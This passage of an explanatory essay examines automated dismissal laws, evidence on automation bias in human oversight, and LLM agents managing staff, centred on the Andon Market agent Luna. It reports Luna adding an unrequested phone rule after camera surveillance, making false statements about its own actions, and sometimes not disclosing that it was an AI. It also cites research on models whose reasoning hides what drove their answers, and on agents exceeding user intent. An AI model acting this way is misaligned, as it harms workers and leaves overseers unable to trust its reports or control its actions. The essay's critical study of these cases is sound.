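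An executive order cannot repeal a state law. The administration has to persuade Congress to override the law or convince a court that it conflicts with the Constitution or an existing federal law. States have long regulated dismissal, which should make California's SB 947 harder to challenge than a law about how companies build AI models. SB 947 also covers statistics and data analytics, so a federal law that blocked only state AI rules might leave the rules on simple scores like Dana's in place.

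As of December 2026, Congress had not passed a general override of state AI laws. A union leader quoted by the California Federation of Labor Unions said that Trump hosted technology executives at the White House and praised "self-regulation" the day before Newsom signed SB 947. Employers in California still have to prepare for July 2027, but a later Congress could cancel the law before the Labor Commissioner has decided many cases under it.

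## Does requiring a human decision protect workers?

SB 947, the Platform Work Directive and Article 22 of the GDPR all rely on a person to make or check the decision. Experiments suggest this protection is weaker than it sounds, because people often accept recommendations they should reject. In some workplaces reviewers do correct the software, mainly where they can look for their own evidence and have the final say. Most of the research concerns hiring, lending, medicine and public services, so it applies only indirectly to dismissal.

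### Green's critique

Ben Green (2021) surveyed 41 policies on human oversight of government algorithms. Some forbid software from making decisions alone, others require that staff be free to override it, and others require "meaningful" human involvement. Green argues that they all rely on people to spot an algorithm's mistakes, and that the evidence suggests people usually can't.

In a 2019 experiment by Green and Chen, participants read the files of criminal defendants awaiting trial, with or without a risk score. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), the score did not make their decisions more accurate, and in some conditions it widened the racial gap in those decisions.

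Green's second objection is that these policies make flawed systems look acceptable. An agency that would hesitate to let a faulty algorithm make decisions alone can adopt it if an employee signs off on each case. When something goes wrong, the agency and the vendor can blame that employee, who had little control over the software. At Dana's company, the supervisor who signed her dismissal letter would be blamed, although someone else set the target of 12 calls an hour.

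Green and a co-author extended the argument to companies in a Slate article. They warned against presenting even "meaningful" human involvement as a cure, according to the Berkman Klein Center's *The False Comfort of Human Oversight as an Antidote to A.I. Harm* (2021).

Green would replace human oversight with what he calls institutional oversight. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one at all and show evidence that the planned human oversight works. The public would then review and approve the plan democratically. That democratic step is hard to apply to a private employer, which has no voters. Approval by a union, a works council or a regulator might be the nearest equivalent.

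### Replies to Green

One reply is that reviewers do catch mistakes. Green himself acknowledges that child-welfare staff overrode many of an algorithm's errors. *Better Together?* (2025), a field experiment in child protection, tested an algorithm that helps staff decide which reports to investigate. Racial and other disparities in investigations were smaller when staff used the algorithm than when they worked without it. They were also smaller than if the agency had simply followed the algorithm, though this comparison is an estimate because staff always made the final decision.

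Another reply is that oversight fails when organisations design it badly. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) offers a framework for designing oversight and applies it to software that scores recorded job interviews. The employer starts by writing down the purpose of the task, the risks (such as scoring applicants below their real suitability) and how much the system does on its own. The German research institute HIIG adds, from a case study of lending, that human judgment is indispensable in ambiguous cases. Many dismissals are ambiguous, including Dana's.

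These replies show that human oversight can work, but a law that only requires a person to decide may not make oversight effective. Assessing families is the main job of child-protection staff, while a warehouse manager may approve warnings between other tasks. The replies therefore don't refute Green's demand for evidence beforehand. Walter (2023) reached a similar conclusion about the EU's AI Act, recommending that regulators test human oversight and not rely on it where it fails to prevent harm.

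### How people respond to bad recommendations

Automation bias is people's tendency to accept a machine's recommendation even when other evidence contradicts it. In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) tested how people respond to racially biased hiring advice, analysing 1,526 decisions by 528 Americans recruited online. For each job, participants had four minutes to read five CVs and choose three people to interview. Two candidates were White, two were equally qualified and Black, Asian or Hispanic, and the fifth was clearly unsuitable.

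The researchers simulated the recommendations, basing the moderate level of bias on how three real language models ranked CVs. The results for well-paid jobs were:

| Software's recommendations | How often participants chose more White than non-White candidates |
|---|---|
| None | 49% |
| One White and one non-White candidate | 49% |
| Favoured White candidates 74% of the time | 75% |
| Only White candidates | 90% |
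| Favoured White candidates 26% of the time | 25% |
| Only non-White candidates | 9% |

Participants followed the moderately biased software almost exactly. Even some who rated its advice poor shifted towards it, and hiring experience made no clear difference. But the main candidates were equally good, so a participant who used the software to break a tie was not choosing a worse employee. The harm appears only across many decisions, so a reviewer who sees one case at a time would struggle to notice it.

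Doctors also follow software when it is wrong. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions from an AI. The researchers deliberately made the suggestion wrong in 12 of the 40 cases. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% of cases correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figure fell from 79.7% to 19.8%.

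Other experiments have found the opposite problem, in which people ignore good advice. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) tested 1,592 members of the public and a group of cadets at West Point, the US military academy. They made an identification, saw advice and could then change their answer. The public switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 9% of trials, and the cadets in 3.9%. Both groups rejected correct advice more often than they switched to a wrong answer. The low switching rates may partly reflect the design, since participants had committed to an answer before they saw the advice.

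*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024) found both problems. The researchers asked 1,411 personnel and banking professionals in Italy and Germany to choose between pairs of applicants for a job or a loan. Some participants had no AI, while others had either a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality or a "generic" one that favoured men and Germans. The researchers told participants which kind they had.

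The professionals were no more likely to follow the fair AI than the discriminatory one, and they followed neither closely. Even when the AI graded one applicant two points higher, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Yet they tended to favour women when they had no AI and favoured men when they used the discriminatory one. A reviewer can therefore distrust software in general and still absorb its bias. The stakes were only a few euros, so people might take more care when deciding about a real job.

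### When recruiters corrected the software

The best evidence that reviewers can correct software in real personnel work comes from Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, where recruiters look for people to contact about vacancies. Since 2023, software has first shown them a list of 100 candidates, based on a comparison of the job advert's text with each CV. Recruiters can use the list, search the database themselves or do both. The system hides candidates' names, photos and gender.

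Kaya and Bogers (2026), in *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, analysed 58,765 of these jobs over 27 months. They calculated how likely women in the database were to be among those chosen, relative to men, so that 1 means equal chances:

| Group of candidates | Women's chances relative to men's |
|---|---|
| The software's top picks | 0.71 |
| People whom recruiters contacted from the software's list | 0.79 |
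| People whom the same recruiters then found by searching | 0.88 |
| People whom recruiters found when they skipped the list | 0.81 |

The first three rows cover the same jobs. Recruiters who reviewed the list removed over a quarter of the gap between men and women, and their own searches afterwards narrowed it further. They ended with a smaller gap than recruiters who never looked at the list, which suggests the software helped them even though its own picks were the most unequal.

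Recruiters chose when to use the list, so the jobs in the last row may differ from the others. Equal chances also do not prove that recruiters contacted the right people, and one of the researchers works for Jobindex. Still, these were professionals doing their ordinary work, and they looked at about 106 CVs per job on average, whereas participants in the experiment by Wilson and colleagues could choose from only five.

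Better software may make reviewers less careful. Kaya and Bogers cite an experiment by Dell'Acqua in which experienced recruiters benefited from a lower-quality AI but did worse than inexperienced recruiters with a higher-quality one. He called this "falling asleep at the wheel". When software is right 95% of the time, reviewers may therefore miss the errors in the other 5%.

### 2.4 minutes a case

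Suppose software at a large company flags 600 workers a day for discipline or dismissal, and three reviewers each work eight hours without a break. They have 3 × 8 × 60 = 1,440 minutes, or 2.4 minutes per worker. If each reviewer takes an hour of breaks, the time per worker falls to 2.1 minutes.

| Possible in 2.4 minutes | Not possible in 2.4 minutes |
|---|---|
| Check that the record belongs to the right worker | Hear the worker's explanation and verify it |
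| Check that the score is below the minimum | Listen to a ten-minute call |
| Look for approved leave on the day in question | Ask a supervisor whether a conveyor jammed |
| See whether the system logged a fault | Find out about a fault that the system did not log |

The reviewer's screen already shows everything in the left-hand column. These checks would catch a mistaken identity or an arithmetic error, but they would not reveal that Dana's callers had been flooded.

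Spending half an hour on each case would take 300 hours a day, or 38 reviewers. Three reviewers could give half an hour to only 48 workers a day, so the company would have to make the software flag far fewer people. Alternatively, the company could sort the cases first. If reviewers spent one minute on each of 500 simple cases, they would have 9.4 minutes for each of the other 100, enough for a short phone call. But they would have to recognise the difficult cases within that one minute, and Dana's case would look simple.

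In *Green*, Hindi (2025) reports that Green told the Financial Times that reviewers are often "on a tight schedule". Employers have some control over this, since they choose the number of reviewers and the threshold for a flag.

### Satisfying "solely" and "primarily"

The simplest way for an employer to get around a "solely" test is to have a token reviewer click "approve" on every case. Even where the law rejects this, a worker will struggle to prove that the reviewer merely deferred to the software. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) concludes that expert testimony is currently the only viable way to prove that automation bias affected a decision. Proof is difficult partly because people may not agree on what the unbiased decision would have been.

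A click is less likely to satisfy a law against relying "primarily" on software, but the employer can change the formula. Suppose Dana's company averages her software score with a rating from her manager. On paper, the software score now counts no more than the manager's rating. But if managers give everyone 80, the combined score is 0.5 × the software score + 40. If the company sets the minimum at 77.5, it dismisses exactly the people whose software score is below 75, as before. Dana's 73.5 becomes 76.75, so she still loses her job.

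Under SB 947, whose reviewers may corroborate a score from the software's own data, the checks that fit into 2.4 minutes might be enough.

### New York City's hiring law

New York City has already tried a law whose scope depends on how much weight an employer gives to software. Since July 2023, Local Law 144 has required employers that use certain automated tools for hiring or promotion to commission a yearly audit for race and gender bias, publish the results and notify applicants. It applies only if the employer uses the software's output in one of three ways:

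- It relies solely on the output.
- It gives the output more weight than any other criterion.
- It lets the output overrule other conclusions, including a person's.

Two employers can therefore use the same product in the same city and have different duties, depending on how each describes its hiring process. An employer that used equal weights, as in Dana's example, would avoid the second test.

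For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers in late 2023, spending up to 30 minutes on each. The researchers found audits from 18 employers and notices from 13. They then contacted the employers, and 23 of the 26 that replied said the law did not apply to them. One employer published an audit with a disclaimer that the law did not cover its tool. Others announced that they did not rely solely on such tools, which is not enough to exempt them.

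These figures do not show that the other employers broke the law. Some may not have used such software or may have sent notices privately, and the sample was largely companies that hire Cornell graduates. The researchers use "null compliance" to describe cases where an outsider cannot tell whether a missing audit is a violation. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) found 116 public audits by early November 2024, more than the earlier count, but the number required is unknown.

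New York City has had the same difficulty. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller called the city's enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The city had trouble spotting violations when employers did not disclose their use of AI, according to a Comptroller's newsletter reposted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025). Enforcement relies on complaints, and applicants are unlikely to complain about software they don't know about.

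SB 947 could have a similar problem, because employers are the first to decide whether they relied "primarily" on software and therefore owe a dismissed worker notice. Seattle's deactivation law avoids the question by applying whether or not software was involved.

### What gives a review force

Reviewers need the authority to overrule the software and must feel safe using that authority. Gaudeul and colleagues interviewed 13 of their participants, who saw their role as representing their employer and were unwilling to challenge its guidelines. When the company's interests conflicted with their own view of fairness, they put the company first. They also wanted clearer guidance on when to override the AI. Jobindex's recruiters, by contrast, could ignore the software and did so for 37% of jobs. The Platform Work Directive's ban on punishing reviewers for doing their job therefore matters in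 practice.

The evidence is stronger for giving reviewers information that did not come from the software, since Jobindex's recruiters chose most equally when they searched for themselves. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarises research showing that asking people to decide before they see the AI's recommendation reduces over-reliance. Explanations help when checking the answer is easier than doing the task alone, but otherwise they can make over-reliance worse. Dana's supervisor should therefore listen to some of her calls and hear her account before seeing the 73.5.

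That clearly takes time, but more time does not guarantee a better decision. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of pathologists' work, notes that earlier findings conflict on whether time pressure increases automation bias, and that the answer may depend on the task. At Jobindex, women's relative chances were 0.73 among candidates whom recruiters saw, 0.78 among those whose details they opened and 0.85 among those they contacted. Kaya and Bogers think closer attention probably explains the increase, but they did not measure how long recruiters spent on each candidate.

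Requiring written reasons only from reviewers who disagree with the software can do harm. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people checked an AI's suggestions while labelling data. They corrected fewer mistakes when a correction took extra effort. A supervisor who can approve a dismissal with one click but must write a page to stop it has the same incentive, so employers should require reasons for both decisions. According to the report, automation bias also seems to vary with accountability, which gives some indirect support for requiring written reasons.

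Publishing overturn rates would show outsiders how often reviewers reject the software's recommendations, but outsiders can't judge the reviews from that rate without an independent check of the software. Suppose auditors investigate a random sample of flagged workers and find that 10% did nothing to justify dismissal. If reviewers overturn only 2% of flags, they are catching at most a fifth of the mistakes. If the software were wrong about only 2% of flagged workers, reviewers with the same overturn rate could be catching every mistake. There seems to be little direct evidence on whether publishing these rates improves reviews. New York's experience suggests that publication must be compulsory, since auditors told researchers that some clients had paid for a bias audit and then not posted it.

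An appeal to someone outside the company matters because internal reviewers answer to the employer whose decision they are checking. The evidence for this comes from individual cases, not experiments. Amazon Flex answered Stephen Normandin's appeal with stock replies. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal found that Uber's reviews were largely symbolic, but its ruling took more than two years. An outside appeal would protect a worker like Dana much better if her employer had to keep paying her until the appeal was decided.

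## Do LLM agents change the stakes?

The scoring systems at Amazon and Uber apply preset rules, such as a limit on idle minutes or a minimum rating. An LLM agent can work without such rules. An employer can ask in ordinary English whether a worker should stay, and the agent will review timesheets, emails and complaints and give an answer with reasons. If it also has access to email and payroll, it can act on that answer. In August 2026 a San Francisco startup announced what it believed was the first dismissal of a person by such an agent, although people prompted the decision, reviewed it and carried it out.

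### Andon Market

Andon Labs tests AI agents by letting them run real businesses. For its shop, Andon Market, the company signed a three-year lease, gave an agent named Luna $100,000, a corporate card and internet access, and told it to make a profit, according to The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human*. The shop opened in April 2026. Luna, which is built on Anthropic's Claude models, chose the stock, set the prices and hired the staff. It hired some of them after a single phone call of 5 to 15 minutes, and sometimes told applicants that it was an AI only if they asked.

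Luna also monitored the staff through still images from a security camera. After one image showed an employee using a phone during a slow hour, Luna added a stricter rule on phones to the staff handbook, according to Claw Times, which cites NBC News. No one had asked for a rule on phones or chosen a limit. Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of Andon Labs, said this felt "dystopian". SUCCESS reports that Luna also set women's pay $2 an hour below a male employee's. Experience might explain the difference, and a handful of employees is too few to establish bias, but California's equal pay law would require an employer to justify it.

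Andon Market's post *On Running a Real Business* appeared in the name of the agent Luna 13 days after the shop opened. In it, Luna wrote that it could "technically" fire employees but would first try to work with them. It also listed the tools it controlled, including the bank account, email, hiring and scheduling.

Andon Labs is the staff's legal employer and guarantees their pay. Fortune (2026) reports that when the company launched the shop, it wrote, "No one's livelihood depends on an AI's judgment alone," and added, "For now." This is an odd safeguard for a company whose Y Combinator profile, *Andon Labs*, calls safety from humans in the loop "a mirage".

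### Seventeen late shifts

Luna wrote a handbook six days before it hired anyone. Under its lateness rule, three unexcused late arrivals within 30 days would lead to a formal written warning, and further lateness could lead to dismissal. One employee then arrived late for 17 of 23 shifts. On one of those 17 shifts, the employee was working alone and opened the shop 68 minutes late, according to TechFeed's summary of a report by The Decoder. Luna formally recorded only six of the late arrivals and did not act on the rest. The employee had also bought snacks on the company card, ignored instructions and left the shop floor without permission.

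Andon Labs says the handbook had "disappeared" from Luna's memory. A language model works only from the text in front of it at a given moment, so an agent that runs for months has to save documents and search for them later. If it does not search for a rule, it works as if there were none. The dismissal came about in five steps:

1. Andon Labs told Luna to do "a deep memory search" for its guidelines and to consider whether the employee was "really the right fit".
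2. Luna found the handbook but proposed only a warning.
3. A researcher pointed out that the employee had already had several formal conversations and a written warning.
4. Luna went through the full history and recommended dismissal. As an alternative, it suggested a final written warning and a two-week improvement plan.
5. People at Andon Labs reviewed the recommendation and dismissed the employee.

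Reports differ on some details. TechFeed says the first proposal was a verbal warning, while Scottish Legal News' *And finally… misanthropic* says it was a formal one. TechFeed and The Star's *A real-life Terminator* (2026) say the model was Claude Opus 4.8, but The Next Web says it was Claude Sonnet 4.6. Luna may have started on Sonnet and switched to Opus, since Opus 4.8 seems to have come out after the shop opened.

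The conflicting reports about earlier warnings matter more, because a record of ignored warnings makes a dismissal easier to defend. The Next Web reports that Luna had given progressive warnings and arranged extra training for months. According to TechFeed, Andon Labs had previously reported that Luna and Mona, the agent in charge of its Stockholm café, gave no warnings for 27 unexcused late arrivals. That report may cover an earlier period. If Luna did issue the written warning, it had lost track of both the warning and the handbook.

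People looked into the case and could have chosen the improvement plan, so this was not an automated dismissal. Andon Labs wrote that "we had to remind her to act". The company also benefits from calling the event a first. Barmann (2026), in *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human*, sees no clear purpose for the shop except to market the startup.

### A lenient boss or a steered one?

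Petersson thinks a human manager would have fired the employee much sooner. Luna's other decisions also suggest leniency. Luna and Mona approved all 26 leave requests. When Luna looked for a replacement, it recommended an applicant with several warning signs. Andon Labs replayed the decision 21 times with various models, and they recommended the applicant every time. The models treated the applicant's frequent job changes as broad experience.

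Luna was lenient, but it also approved a seven-day working week that may have broken California labour law. Some of the other staff described working under an AI agent as "nauseating and disgusting", according to ynet's *לראשונה* (2026).

Alternatively, a person may have steered the agent toward recommending dismissal. Asking whether someone is "really the right fit" hints at the answer, and Luna recommended dismissal only after a second prompt. An employer could prompt an agent this way to get the dismissal it wants, along with a document that makes the decision look like the software's independent conclusion.

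But both prompts pointed Luna to relevant facts. A human manager who learned of an earlier written warning might also move from a warning to dismissal, and this employee was late for 74% of shifts. To test whether the prompts steered Luna or only informed it, Andon Labs could have given the same prompts about an employee who had been late twice. If Luna had still recommended dismissal, the prompts would clearly have caused the recommendation.

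The hiring replays come closer to such a test. After Andon Labs reminded the models of the dismissed employee's conduct, they recommended checking the applicant's references before hiring in 18 of the 21 replays. Luna could not reach any of the referees, but it gave the applicant a paid trial shift and recommended hiring anyway. The models did the same in 17 of the 21 replays, so in most cases the reminder changed their advice only briefly. Andon Labs finally required at least one reference, and the applicant did not get the job.

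Both readings may therefore describe the same tendency to go along with whoever is asking. An agent with this tendency will approve a worker's leave and later agree when the owner wants to dismiss that worker. The owner has the advantage because they write the instructions and decide which records the agent can see.

### Seven models, one case

Andon Labs also replayed the dismissal with seven models, three times each. Four recommended dismissal every time, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra never did. Andon Labs then tested GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model known for flattering its users, after someone on X predicted it would not fire the employee. The model recommended dismissal in 20% of runs.

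Andon Labs concluded that more capable models are more likely to recommend dismissal. GPT-4o fits that pattern, but Terra, a recent model, does not, and Andon Labs gave no reason for Terra's result. Three runs are also very few. A model that recommends dismissal 80% of the time has a 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 51% chance of doing so in all three runs, and a model that recommends it 20% of the time has the same chance of never doing so. Terra and GPT-4o may therefore be equally likely to recommend dismissal.

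The differences between models still matter to workers. If two shops have the same handbook and each have an equally late employee, one may dismiss theirs and the other may not, because the shops use different models. A model update could also change how strict a shop is without anyone there intending it.

An LLM agent's answer can also vary between runs, so a manager who dislikes one answer can ask again. If a model recommends dismissal in 20% of runs and the runs are independent, three runs give a 49% chance of at least one recommendation to dismiss. The manager could keep that recommendation and delete the other answers.

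Petersson worries that companies are training models to be "more ruthless and follow goals". The replays do not test this, because he believes a human manager would have dismissed the employee too. A more useful test would involve a worker whom a good manager would keep, such as Dana, the insurance agent whose score fell after a flood.

### Managers who ask a chatbot

Managers can involve a language model in a dismissal without an agent like Luna, by pasting an employee's emails into a chatbot and asking what to do.

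The largest such plan to become public concerned the US government. In February 2025 federal employees received an email asking them to list, in about five bullet points, what they had done the previous week. Elon Musk, who was leading the government's cost-cutting drive, wrote that he would treat silence as resignation. NBC News then reported, citing unnamed sources, that a language model would read the replies to assess whether each person's job was necessary. Musk denied this and said the email only checked that employees were able to reply. Several agencies told their staff not to answer, and the government's personnel office dropped the exercise that August. There is no public evidence that a model decided whether anyone kept their job.

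The plan had only become feasible in the last few years. The White House said that more than a million employees answered the first email. Reading a million replies at 30 seconds each would take 8,333 hours, or a week's work for 208 people. A language model could read them in a day, but it would be judging employees by how they described their work, so a nurse who wrote "treated patients" might look less necessary than an official who described four meetings in detail.

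The most frequently cited survey on managers and chatbots is ResumeBuilder's, which supporters of California's SB 947 used. It covered 1,342 American managers in June 2025. Of these, 60% used AI for decisions about their staff, and 64% of that group, or about 38% of all the managers, said they used it for dismissals. Fortune (2025) concluded from the results that many companies talk about how staff should use language models but far fewer provide coherent training or guidelines.

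The 38% is a weak estimate of how many managers let a chatbot influence whom they dismiss. The company behind the survey, ResumeBuilder, gains publicity from striking results, and it surveyed an online panel. Using AI for a dismissal could mean asking "Should I fire him?" or getting help with a letter's grammar after deciding. The survey also did not count dismissals, so a manager who used AI for one dismissal counts as much as one who does so every month.

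Broad survey questions can produce very high figures. In a 2023 survey of 300 American personnel managers by Capterra, a website that reviews software, 98% said that software and algorithms would help them decide on layoffs that year. The figure is so high that the managers were probably counting ordinary software such as spreadsheets. A better survey would ask managers about their most recent dismissal, what they typed into the chatbot and whether they had already decided to dismiss the worker.

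### How language models judge people

Few published studies test how language models judge existing employees. Many more test how they judge job applicants, a similar task because the model compares people using text. But a CV doesn't include conduct records or complaints from colleagues, so the results apply only indirectly to dismissal.

In *Measuring Gender and Racial Biases in Large Language Models* (2025), An, Huang and colleagues had five models score about 361,000 invented CVs. The models gave women higher scores than men with similar qualifications, but Black men lower scores than comparable White men. The researchers estimated that these biases could change an applicant's chance of being hired by 1 to 3 percentage points.

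In *Gender and Positional Biases in LLM-Based Hiring Decisions*, Rozado (2025) asked 22 models to choose between two equally qualified candidates. They chose the one with a woman's name about 57% of the time and the one listed first in the prompt about 64% of the time, so order mattered more than gender. A manager who asks a model which of five employees to let go may influence the answer by the order in which they list the names.

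The rest of the prompt can also affect whether a model discriminates. *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) found that instructions not to discriminate worked well in simple tests, but stopped working reliably when the prompts included realistic details, such as a description of the company's culture and an instruction to accept only the best 10% of applicants. Interview rates then differed by up to 12%, in favour of women and Black candidates. A model could therefore pass an audit that uses short, simple prompts and still discriminate in real use.

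The results of these studies conflict on whether models favour or penalise Black applicants, perhaps because the studies used different models and prompts. An employer therefore cannot correct for a model's bias by assuming its direction. All three studies tested models that are now old. Newer ones may do better, but an employer would need to test the model it uses with its own instructions and records.

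Such tests are easier to run on a language model than on a supervisor, who would remember the first decision when asked to repeat it. An auditor can change an employee's name from Emily to Jamal, leave everything else the same and run the case through the model 100 times with each name.

### Reading everything

The biggest practical difference from older systems is that a language model can use almost any text. Dana's scoring program used the number of calls she took but not what the callers said. An agent with transcripts could detect that half the callers mentioned a flood and recommend keeping her. This is the best argument for using agents in management, since the scores at Amazon, Uber and Dana's company all went wrong by leaving out the reason for a bad number.

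The same ability makes surveillance much cheaper. Suppose each of 20 employees writes 100 messages a day, averaging 75 words each. A person reading 250 words a minute would need ten hours to read all 150,000 words. For a language model, that is about 200,000 tokens (words or parts of words), which would cost $1 at $5 per million. Few employers would pay someone to read every message, but many could afford a dollar a day. The agent would also read complaints about the boss and messages about joining a union.

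Small employers could use agents for the same reason. Xsolla needed a "big data team" to score its staff in 2021, whereas a café owner can ask a chatbot for about $20 a month. The main federal law against job discrimination does not apply to firms with fewer than 15 employees, so some of these owners have few legal limits on whom they dismiss. But many have no personnel department, and a chatbot may tell them to give a warning first, as Luna did. Andon Market has yet to make a profit, and staff at Andon Labs had to step in repeatedly, so it does not show that small firms can afford a full agent.

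### Judging without a rule

Workers at Amazon's Staten Island warehouse could look up the consequence of 60 minutes off task, but they would have no such rule to check if an agent judged whether they were "the right fit." This would also weaken quota-disclosure laws such as California's AB 701, because an employer whose agent weighs everything together could argue, more plausibly than Amazon has, that it has no fixed quotas to disclose.

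A written rule did not solve the problem at Andon Market. Ordinary timekeeping software would have flagged the third late arrival, but Luna left 11 unrecorded. That helped this employee for a while, but a colleague whose lateness Luna happened to record could have received a warning for the same conduct. An employer can avoid this by using simple software to count late arrivals and the language model only to look for explanations.

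Agents also give reasons, which older systems seldom did. Amazon Flex's email to Neddra Lira said only that she had violated the terms of service, while Luna listed four grounds for dismissal. A worker can dispute specific grounds, and Andon Labs could check them against the records. But a well-written explanation can be false. OECD's *AI Store Manager Lies, Surveils Workers, and Makes Erroneous Decisions* (2026), an entry in an AI incident database, lists false statements by Luna, including some about its own actions.

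The facts an LLM agent cites for a recommendation may all be true without being what produced it. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues added hints to test questions and looked at cases where the hint changed the model's answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's written reasoning mentioned the hint in 25% of those cases, and DeepSeek R1's in 39%. These were 2025 models answering exam-style questions, but if the same happens in personnel decisions, a dismissal letter could cite lateness when the deciding factor was an email about a union meeting.

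This makes it harder to give the kind of explanation the CJEU required in Dun & Bradstreet Austria. Dana's employer could calculate what would have changed her result. With an agent, the employer would have to remove one fact at a time, run the case repeatedly and see how often the recommendation changed.

### Acting and being argued with

Uber's systems were already suspending drivers automatically in 2018, but each did only a narrow set of things that engineers had planned. Luna could write to staff, change their shifts and spend money, and it made mistakes with all three. It ordered 1,000 toilet seat covers for the staff bathroom, tried to hire a painter in Afghanistan and lost the staff rota the day after the shop opened. A mistaken dismissal would be much harder to undo than a surplus order, because the worker may have missed a month's rent by the time it is reversed.

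Agents may also do things that nobody requested. OpenAI found that in coding tasks GPT-5.6 was more likely than GPT-5.5 to go beyond what the user intended, though the rates were low. Personnel work differs from coding, but an agent asked for a report on lateness could similarly send warnings that the employer did not want. The simplest precaution is to give the agent no access to payroll, logins or dismissal letters.

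Workers can argue with an agent but not with a fixed formula. The Conversation describes a man named Diallo who lost his job because a former manager had not renewed his contract on a new computer system. Other automated systems then took over, and his managers could neither explain the dismissal nor overrule it. The article attributes this to the absence of AI, since the software contained no information about personnel matters. An agent might have accepted his explanation after one message.

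An LLM agent might also accept a bad explanation. In an earlier experiment by Andon Labs and Anthropic, Anthropic staff persuaded a shopkeeping agent called Claudius to sell them tungsten cubes at a loss. An easily persuaded agent would favour confident and articulate workers over those who write poorly or in a second language. Workers might also gain by having the right chatbot write for them. *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (Xu, Li and Jiang, 2025) found that, in simulated hiring, applicants who wrote their CVs with the same model that judged them were 23% to 60% more likely to be shortlisted than equally qualified applicants who wrote their own.

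Arguing with an agent also works only if it responds and can change the result. When two people from a Boston hospital's digital psychiatry division tried to buy something at Andon Market in June, Luna was offline and the employee had no authority to take their money. They spent about two weeks emailing about two mugs, and Luna sometimes did not reply. A dismissed worker might have the same experience. De Stefano (2025) argues more generally that algorithmic systems increase employers' power through processes that are hard to scrutinise or contest. An agent that politely discusses a dismissal but cannot reverse it would fit that description.

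### Do legal definitions cover agents?

On paper, most of these rules cover LLM agents. The EU's AI Act defines AI as a system that infers from its input how to produce outputs such as recommendations or decisions, which plainly includes language models. Article 22 of the GDPR applies to any kind of automated processing, and SB 947 covers AI that produces a recommendation, as Luna did.

The AI Act's high-risk category fits less well because it depends on a system's intended purpose. Software sold for ranking employees qualifies, but a general chatbot isn't intended for that, and its maker's usage policy may restrict it. But an employer who turns a general system into a tool for deciding on dismissals can become the "provider" and take on the vendor's duties. A café owner who sets up an agent to manage three waiters is unlikely to know about these duties or be able to meet them.

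Someone must also be legally responsible for what an agent does. At Andon Market this is simple, because Andon Labs is the employer. University of Miami Business Law Review's *From Hire to Fire* notes that dismissal by AI can lead to wrongful termination claims. It also discusses *Mobley v. Workday*, in which a man over 40 sued the maker of software that had screened his applications for more than 100 jobs, none of which he got. The court let his claim proceed as a nationwide collective action. That case is about hiring and software made for hiring, so it does not settle whether the maker of a general chatbot could be liable for a dismissal.

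The laws have a bigger gap in practice. They are written for an employer that adopts a system, knows what it does and can tell workers about it. When a manager consults a chatbot on a personal phone, the company has not adopted a system and may not know that it owes the worker a notice. The worker will see only a letter with the manager's name on it. Under Article 22, the worker could argue that the manager "drew strongly" on the chatbot's answer, but the only evidence may be a conversation that the manager can delete. Employers could close part of this gap by allowing such questions only on company accounts that log every prompt and answer. A court could then see how the manager worded the question and how many times the manager asked it.

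## Should automated dismissal be banned outright?

Logs and notices make a dismissal easier to challenge, but employers can still automate it. An outright ban would stop employers from letting software dismiss anyone, however accurate the software was. Supporters think it can be wrong to automate a dismissal even when the worker should have been dismissed. Opponents think workers need good decisions, which people often fail to make.

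### The case for a ban

One argument for a ban is that an employer who dismisses someone owes them an explanation from a person who is accountable for it. Software could show Dana exactly which figure led to her dismissal. But if she replies that 12 calls an hour was an unreasonable target during a flood, she needs someone who can change their mind and who may later have to defend the decision to a judge.

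*Regulating algorithmic management* (Adams-Prassl, Abraha and colleagues, 2023) makes a version of this argument. It points out that employment law works by holding people responsible for how they use a manager's powers. When an employer relies on a vendor's scoring system, part of that responsibility shifts to the vendor, and it becomes unclear who made the decision. The paper adds that flexibility and empathy depend on human judgment, so managing workers without it risks violating their dignity.

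The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson provides a second argument in her book *Private Government*, which is about bosses in general, not software. She calls most American workplaces dictatorships because bosses are "largely unaccountable to those who are governed" (quoted in Maden 2026). Her main point, quoted in the Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of the book, is that the workplace is a problem "of government, not of markets". In most of the United States, an employer may legally dismiss someone for being "too attractive" or for their politics, according to Jacobin's *Where Despots Rule* (2017). Even if a boss would never do this, he could, so the staff have to keep him happy. On this view, unchecked power over a livelihood is wrong even when the boss uses it well. Automation extends that power by removing the supervisor who might refuse to carry out a dismissal.

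However, a supervisor who can fire Dana on a whim dominates her too, and a ban on automated dismissal would only put him back in charge. Requiring a good reason for every dismissal, as most European countries do, is a better answer to Anderson than a ban. Having software apply a published rule to everyone might even restrain the supervisor, although the employer could rewrite the rule.

The third argument is that software repeats its mistakes. Suppose managers at three companies each misjudge 10% of good workers, independently of one another. A good worker who works for each company in turn has a 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.1% chance of being misjudged by all three. If the companies use the same software and it always misjudges the same 10% of good workers, the chance is 10%. Adams-Prassl and his co-authors worry that similar flaws in different systems will hurt the same people repeatedly.

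Opponents can reply that a shared mistake is easier to fix, since a vendor can correct one program faster than companies can retrain thousands of managers. But someone has to notice the mistake first, and the workers most likely to point it out have just lost their jobs.

### What the Oxford proposal would forbid

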